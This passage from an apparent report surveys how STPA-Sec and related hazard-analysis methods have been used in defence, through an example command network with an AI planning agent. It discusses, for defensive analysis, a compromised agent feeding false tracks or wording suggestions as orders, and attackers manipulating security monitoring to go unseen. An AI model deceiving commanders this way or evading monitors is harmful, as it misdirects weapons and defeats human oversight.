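The last objection is that STPA-Sec produces a long list of scenarios without showing which are likely. Yu et al. admit that their own version has the same weakness, and note that designers have limited resources for fixes. Bakirtzis and colleagues think that public databases can help to show how likely a threat is. That seems optimistic, because a database entry shows that a flaw exists in some product, but not that an enemy will use it against this drone.

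Security teams often rank flaws by how easy they are to exploit, and a headquarters could rank the agent's commands the same way. Exploiting an order that the system is designed to obey takes no skill, so the agent's authorised commands would go to the top of the list, ahead of the gateway.

### Which question each approach answers

Analysts search for vulnerabilities to learn whether someone can make a component do what its owners have forbidden, and use STPA-Sec to identify the harm that could follow from what the owners allow, including the reports they let people rely on. The two sets of findings go out of date for different reasons, so a headquarters has to revisit them at different times.

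| Question about the example network | Approach | When to ask again |
|---|---|---|
| Could the gateway accept a launch order from the agent? | Search for flaws | After a software update or a newly published flaw |
| When would it be dangerous for the agent to move a drone? | STPA-Sec | When the agent's powers or the mission change |
| What would the fires cell do if the agent lied about a track? | STPA-Sec | When the cell gains or loses a source of information |
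| Who could read the convoy schedules? | Data-flow diagram | When someone adds a link or a place to store data |
| Which known flaws could lead to friendly deaths? | Mission Aware | When either the mission or the list of flaws changes |

If time allows, the headquarters should do the STPA-Sec analysis first, because it helps the security team decide where to look for flaws. The team in the example scanned 36 terminals and left out the gateway. An analyst who had marked launch orders as the most dangerous commands in the network could have told the team to start with the gateway.

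## How defense organisations have used the method

Defence was one of the first fields to try STPA on a real system, but it has been slow to adopt it widely. *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) reports that carmakers were using Leveson's methods widely and aviation increasingly, while defence was only starting to. Published findings are even scarcer, because a list of the dangerous commands in a weapon system would help an enemy. The table sorts the main public cases by how close each came to a command network in service.

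| System | Who analysed it | Status of the system | Connection with command |
|---|---|---|---|
| US missile defence | Missile Defense Agency and a contractor | Real, close to deployment | Joins sensors, commanders and interceptors |
| US Air Force missions | Cyber teams at individual bases | Real, in service | Varies, and can include an air operations center |
| Norwegian drone swarm | Norwegian Defence Research Establishment | Real, flown in exercises | Operators direct up to three drones |
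| Canadian over-the-horizon radar | An MIT thesis writer | Real programme | Gives warning of threats |
| Defense Department software pipeline | Air Force Academy and MITRE, a research organisation | Published reference design | Indirect, through the software it produces |
| Aerial refuelling; a small drone | Air Force graduate student; Air Force cadets | Notional | Slight |

### The missile defence assessment

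In the mid-2000s, the US Missile Defense Agency was connecting ships, radars, command software and interceptor missiles into one system for shooting down ballistic missiles. Separate programmes, each with its own safety work, had developed many of the parts. The agency also needed to know whether the combined system might launch an interceptor by mistake.

Steven Pereira, the system's safety officer, wrote the public account with two employees of a contractor, Safeware Engineering Corporation. The assessment covered two versions of the system, Limited Defensive Operations and Block 04. It dealt with accidents rather than attacks, since STPA-Sec did not exist yet.

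The analysts started when much of the system already existed, so they treated each unsafe command as a hypothesis and checked the requirements, designs and test records to see whether it could happen. Where a safeguard was missing, they could recommend a design change, a different maintenance or test procedure, or a workaround for the operators. A headquarters that had already installed a planning agent would be in much the same position.

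None of the real findings is public. Pereira and colleagues illustrate the method with the fictional interceptor, and Leveson adds another scenario from the same system. The fire control computer sends "fire enable" to the launch station, then sends "fire disable" when the target turns out to be friendly. The commands travel on different channels, so if the first is delayed and arrives last, the launch station stays ready to fire at a friendly target. In the example network, the staff and the planning agent also send drones orders over separate links, so a drone could receive a cancellation before the order it cancels. Numbering the orders would let the drone ignore the older one.

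It is less clear what the assessment changed. Pereira and colleagues report that managers used the results to decide which risks to accept and to plan fixes for others. Leveson went much further in a chapter of *An STPA Primer* (2013), claiming that two people found so many flaws in three months that the agency delayed deployment for six months to fix them. Neither Pereira and colleagues nor Leveson's 2019 account mentions a delay. Leveson's two accounts also date the work differently, to 2003 and 2005. The delay may well have happened, since an agency has little reason to publicise one, but the only evidence for it is a statement by the method's inventor.

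If the figures are right, the assessment took at most six months of one person's work, which is little for a system of this size and close to what Google's first pilot took.

The case is weaker evidence on whether STPA is better than older methods. STPA found new problems after standard hazard analysis, but the individual programmes had mostly worked on their own parts of the system, while the STPA team looked at how the parts fitted together. A team that applied an older method to the whole system might also have found new problems.

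### Functional Mission Analysis for Cyber

William Young adapted STPA-Sec into Functional Mission Analysis for Cyber (FMA-C), a method for military cyber staff. FMA-C is probably the most widely used descendant of STPA in any armed force. According to the Sustainability Leaders Network's undated biography, *William Young*, the US Air Force directed all its new mission defense teams to use functional mission analysis as their baseline method, and its chief information officer required all the service's cyber professionals to learn it.

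A mission defense team is a group of cyber specialists who protect one weapon system. In the Air Force, "weapon system" covers both an F-22 fighter and an air operations center, the headquarters that writes and carries out the daily orders for aircraft. In AFCEA's *Defensive Teams Help Protect the Air Force Mission*, Brigadier General Chad Raduege, who was in charge of cyberspace at Air Combat Command, explained how a team begins. Its members ask a pilot what has to happen before takeoff, such as getting fuel, bombs, orders and the details of the mission. They then work out which computer systems the pilot relies on at each step, and find out from intelligence analysts who might attack those systems.

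Air Force Space Command had started the practice by analysing how it flew satellites. Raduege also praised a team at a weather wing in Nebraska that had identified threats to the forecasts it sends out, but did not describe those threats and would not tell AFCEA how many teams existed.

The early results were poor. In February 2017 the Air Force's design centre, CyberWorx, brought together more than 40 people from the service and industry to work out why. Air Force CyberWorx's *Functional Mission Analysis for the Air Force Cyber Squadron Initiative* (2017) reports that only a handful of the units taking part in the previous fiscal year had managed to carry out an analysis and keep it going. The group found several reasons:

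- The training was too academic for people to apply at their own bases.
- Units had no common format for their results and no good way to share them.
- Many team members still had to provide ordinary computer support.
- The cyber squadrons owned the analysis, but other units owned the missions.

The last problem is a fault in a control structure, because the teams had a responsibility but no authority to make pilots or missile crews explain their work. CyberWorx proposed giving the job to the wing, the larger unit that commands both the cyber squadron and the people flying the missions. It also proposed a travelling team of experts to help beginners.

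#### How much of STPA-Sec survives in it

Public descriptions of functional mission analysis are mostly about what a mission depends on. CyberWorx defines it as a way to identify a mission's cyber dependencies, so that a team knows which systems to defend. This is only part of STPA-Sec, in which analysts also identify when each command would be dangerous.

Ungerman (2016), in *Achieving Mission Assurance Against a Cyber Threat with the Defense Acquisition System*, uses the F-16 as an example. If the Air Force decided that the aircraft's most important task was hitting moving targets with 500-pound weapons, an analysis might find that the pilot could manage without the head-up display, which projects flight information in front of the pilot's eyes. The Air Force could then spend its money protecting something else. Ungerman, a former test squadron commander, concedes that the F-16's electronics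 are so interconnected that a flaw in one system may threaten them all. In that case, ranking the systems by importance would save less work than it seems to.

Ungerman also writes the risk to a mission as a product:

mission risk = f(threat) × f(vulnerability) × f(impact)

If any factor is zero, so is the risk. This makes sense for an outside attacker who needs a way in. But if an analyst counts only software flaws as vulnerabilities, the formula gives a risk of zero for the planning agent's false tracks.

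A dependency map of the example network would have a similar gap. A mission defense team would ask the strike officer what a strike requires, learn that the targets come from the planning agent, and mark the agent's computers as important to defend. This would help keep attackers away from the agent, but it would not protect the officer from an agent that was already compromised unless the team also asked what would happen if the target nominations were false. FMA-C's parent method includes that question, and a well-trained team might ask it, but there is little about it in the public descriptions.

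#### An outside check

Most claims for these methods come from people who developed them. Leveson, for example, writes that Air Force evaluations found the systems approach to cybersecurity "much more effective", but cites only Young's dissertation. Leveson's 2013 chapter also mentions a one-day workshop that led to a recommendation for a larger controlled comparison on Air Force missions. That comparison would be better evidence than anything described here.

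The research organisation RAND has studied the matter more independently, though Air Combat Command sponsored the work. For *Wing-Level Mission Assurance for a Cyber-Contested Environment*, Snyder, Mayer and colleagues (2021) interviewed wing commanders, mission defense teams and intelligence staff. They recommended that each wing map its missions with FMA-C "or a similar method". This supports mapping missions but does not favour FMA-C over other methods. *Cyber Mission Thread Analysis* describes RAND's own alternative, which also defines a mission without specifying particular systems. RAND recommends that the Air Force test it.

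Some of the problems from 2017 apparently remained. Snyder and colleagues wanted the Air Force's university to help students move from simple classroom examples to a real wing's complicated missions, and to supply model analyses for them to copy. They also wanted higher commands to check the quality of finished analyses and to teach wing commanders how to use them.

They also proposed taking the mapping away from the mission defense teams, which would only defend systems. A separate group would map the wing's missions, plan how to continue after an attack and advise the commander during one. This makes sense for a compromised agent, because replacing its work with human planning is a job for people who understand convoys and drones, and cyber specialists may not.

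RAND also found gaps in authority above the wing. Snyder and colleagues found it unclear where responsibility for a weapon's cybersecurity began and ended. Those who might be responsible included the command that operates the weapon, the office that manages it, the officials who approve its network connections and the Air Force's cyber headquarters. After an attack, each might wait for another to act.

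A wing commander's authority depends on the wing. The commander of a fighter wing can ground the aircraft, but a wing that runs an intelligence network often serves a mission that belongs to somebody else, so its commander can make some decisions only together with the mission's owner. If that network contained a compromised agent, the commander, though closest to the problem, might not be able to shut it down alone, which would be hazard H-4 in the example network.

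### A drone swarm in Norway and a radar in Canada

The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment has applied an extension called STPA-Coordination to Valkyrie, a system in which people direct small groups of partly autonomous drones. The drones can avoid collisions, land themselves and recognise objects in their camera images. The armed forces have used the system in large exercises, including for digitally assisted fire support. This is the case in the table closest to the example network's mix of people, software and drones.

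*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* draws on a five-day course for operators, with a day and a half in the classroom, one day in a simulator and two and a half days of flying. Trainees took turns as mission operator, who assigns tasks and watches the results, and vehicle operator, who handles launches, landings and batteries. The researchers recorded radio calls, system messages and debriefings. They then modelled who controlled whom and looked for unsafe commands under nine headings, such as authority, communication and predictability.

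Their detailed example comes from two test sessions on February 1, 2024. Strong gusts interrupted one, and the trainees completed the other under low cloud and in poor visibility. The researchers identified three main problems across the course.

| Problem | What happened | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear authority | Operators sometimes could not tell an order from a colleague's suggestion, especially while swapping roles | Show on the screen who has command |
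| Too many alerts | Messages such as "new detection" sometimes overwhelmed operators, who missed cues or reacted late | Filter the alerts and rank them |
| Unpredictable automation | Operators were unsure which sensor had priority and whether a drone would continue its task | Make task status clearer and explain the drones' behaviour |

The drones' automatic fallback procedures worked reliably when a link failed or a battery ran low. The problem was that the operators misunderstood what the drones were doing, which is a fault in their process model.

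An attacker could exploit each of these problems. For example, a compromised planning agent could word a suggestion like an order. The Norwegian researchers did not look for deliberate causes, so this extends their findings.

The paper's conclusion claims that the new constraints and training directly improved coordination, but the results section describes them only as proposals and reports no before-and-after measurements. The paper is therefore good evidence that the method can organise observations of a real system, but not that operators became safer. Instructors had already noticed lost radio contact and confusion over roles, which prompted the analysis, so it is hard to judge how much STPA-Coordination added to an ordinary debriefing.

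In an MIT thesis, *Using a System-Theoretic Approach for Cyber Mission Assurance*, Kim (2023) studied the Royal Canadian Air Force's over-the-horizon radar system. Canada and the United States defend North American airspace through a joint command, which needs early warning of threats. This case is further from command because a radar doesn't order anyone to fire. It is still relevant to the fires cell's problem because the radar helps determine what commanders believe is in the sky, much as the agent's track feed does in the example. The thesis shows academic interest in a real defence programme, which is weaker evidence of use than an assessment by the air force itself.

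### Notional systems

Researchers can publish much more about an invented system than about a real one. For a thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, Span tailored STPA-Sec into three phases and tried it on a fictional aerial refuelling system. The phases were meant to produce security requirements for the concept, criteria for the design and specifications for the architecture. The detailed case study was at the conceptual level, where changes are cheapest. Young co-authored the journal version.

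Feighery and colleagues, including Span, later applied the same approach to the Defense Department's scheme for building software. They put the architecture before the design. Their counts show how quickly the work grows.

| Phase | What the analysts produced | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual analysis | Losses | 3 |
| Conceptual analysis | Hazards | 5 |
| Architectural analysis | Control actions, shared among 8 kinds of performer | 67 |
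| Design analysis | Constraints for one control action, security monitoring | 10 |

The monitoring example shows the step between the last two rows. If operators don't monitor the system, start too late or stop too soon, intruders can go unnoticed. Monitoring can also do harm if an attacker tampers with it or if it uses up computing power that the software needs. From these unsafe actions, the team derived constraints such as running the monitoring without interruption and keeping its resource use below a threshold.

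Those two constraints could conflict. An attacker might flood the system with suspicious events until the monitoring had to either pause or exceed its limit. Finding such a conflict on paper is useful, but someone still has to decide which constraint takes priority. Feighery and colleagues also describe an attacker who learns how the monitoring works and manipulates it to get in unseen.

If every control action produced ten constraints, the full analysis would have 670. The team used a streamlined procedure for the design phase because the system was so large. Analysts of a real command network would have to make similar choices about where to go into detail, and they should record what they leave out.

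*A STPA-Sec Case Study* (Sayers, Feighery and Span, 2020) describes how two Air Force Academy cadets analysed a notional small drone over one semester, with help from their instructor and from drone operators. The study suggests that beginners can produce an analysis if they have guidance and access to people who know the work, which is encouraging for a headquarters with few specialists.

Nobody was building the refuelling system or the small drone, so neither study could show that a requirement had prevented an attack or changed a design. The three studies share an author, Span, and two also share Feighery, so they are better read as the work of one group refining its approach than as three independent tests.

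### Advice, requirements and proof of use

Official documents can make a method look more established than it is. A guidebook may recommend an analysis that few programmes carry out, and a standard may require programmes to find hazards without specifying a method. Functional mission analysis seems to have the strongest official backing, if Young's biography is right that the Air Force directed its mission defense teams to use it. But CyberWorx found that few of the early units had kept an analysis going, so even a direct order may not lead units to use the method much.

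Weapons programmes were under less pressure to carry out functional mission analysis. Ungerman wanted one for every major weapon system, repeated before each development milestone, but the Defense Department's July 2015 cybersecurity testing guidebook did not require it. Ungerman worried that a manager short of time and money could pass a security assessment without examining what mattered most to the mission.

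The Department of the Air Force's *Systems Security Engineering Cyber Guidebook* (2021) advises the offices that buy and maintain weapons. Version 4.0 has one appendix on breaking down a system's functions to find those critical to the mission or to safety, and another on tracing the paths an attacker could take. An office could use STPA-Sec to help with the first. The guidebook tells offices to tailor its guidance to the size of their programme, so two offices could follow it and do quite different amounts of analysis.

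The main US standard for system safety, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E), has more force because contracts can cite it. It covers hazards in both hardware and software. If a contract cites the standard but names no specific task, only its definitions and general requirements are compulsory, so a buyer who wants a particular kind of hazard analysis needs to ask for it. *System Safety Reference Documents*, a list of safety publications, dates the E revision to May 2012. Young and Leveson had not yet published STPA-Sec then.

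AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a guide for people who buy defence equipment, explains that programmes must assess hazards from AI and autonomous weapons as part of the system safety process. A programme must therefore consider what a planning agent might do wrong, but it does not have to use STPA. It could instead try to meet the requirement by estimating how often the agent makes mistakes.

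*System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025), issued by the engineering society SAE, makes it easier for buyers to ask for STPA by name. It defines the method's terms, steps and expected results, and companies can use it to help meet contractual requirements, including those for security engineering. It could also give a reviewing officer something to compare an analysis with, which the US aviation regulator lacked when Thomas and Van Houdt studied the problem. The standard covers only how to do an STPA, so any requirement to do one has to come from elsewhere.

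For AI specifically, Crombie (2025) explains how STPA could support the Aerospace Trusted AI Framework by identifying risks to trust, turning them into requirements for the model and the system around it, and deriving rules for monitoring them. This would suit the example network, where many of the most useful safeguards are outside the agent. Crombie recommends this approach but does not report the results of using it.

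### AI agents in command networks

None of the cases above analyses an AI agent that plans operations or gives orders in a military command network. Classified work may exist, since an armed force that had worked out how a compromised agent could misdirect its weapons would have good reason to keep the findings secret. The missile defence assessment shows how little an armed force might reveal even if it published something.

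Of these cases, Valkyrie is the closest to the example network, but its operators assign the tasks, and the study concerns confusion that arises without any intent to deceive. The study also cites work by Pennington and colleagues that applied STPA-Coordination to air combat and to teams of people and AI agents. That work is closer in subject to the example network, but coordinating two aircraft in a fight is a different problem from running a headquarters that receives all its target tracks from one source.

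In 2019, Leveson argued that engineers could not make AI trustworthy enough for nuclear command, control and communications, even with new methods of analysis, and that its use there should be ruled out. The objection was about whether anyone could justify trusting AI, so the large gains in its capability since then do not by themselves answer it. Removing the agent from the example network would reduce its tasking reach to zero, but the staff would have to plan every convoy route and drone flight themselves.
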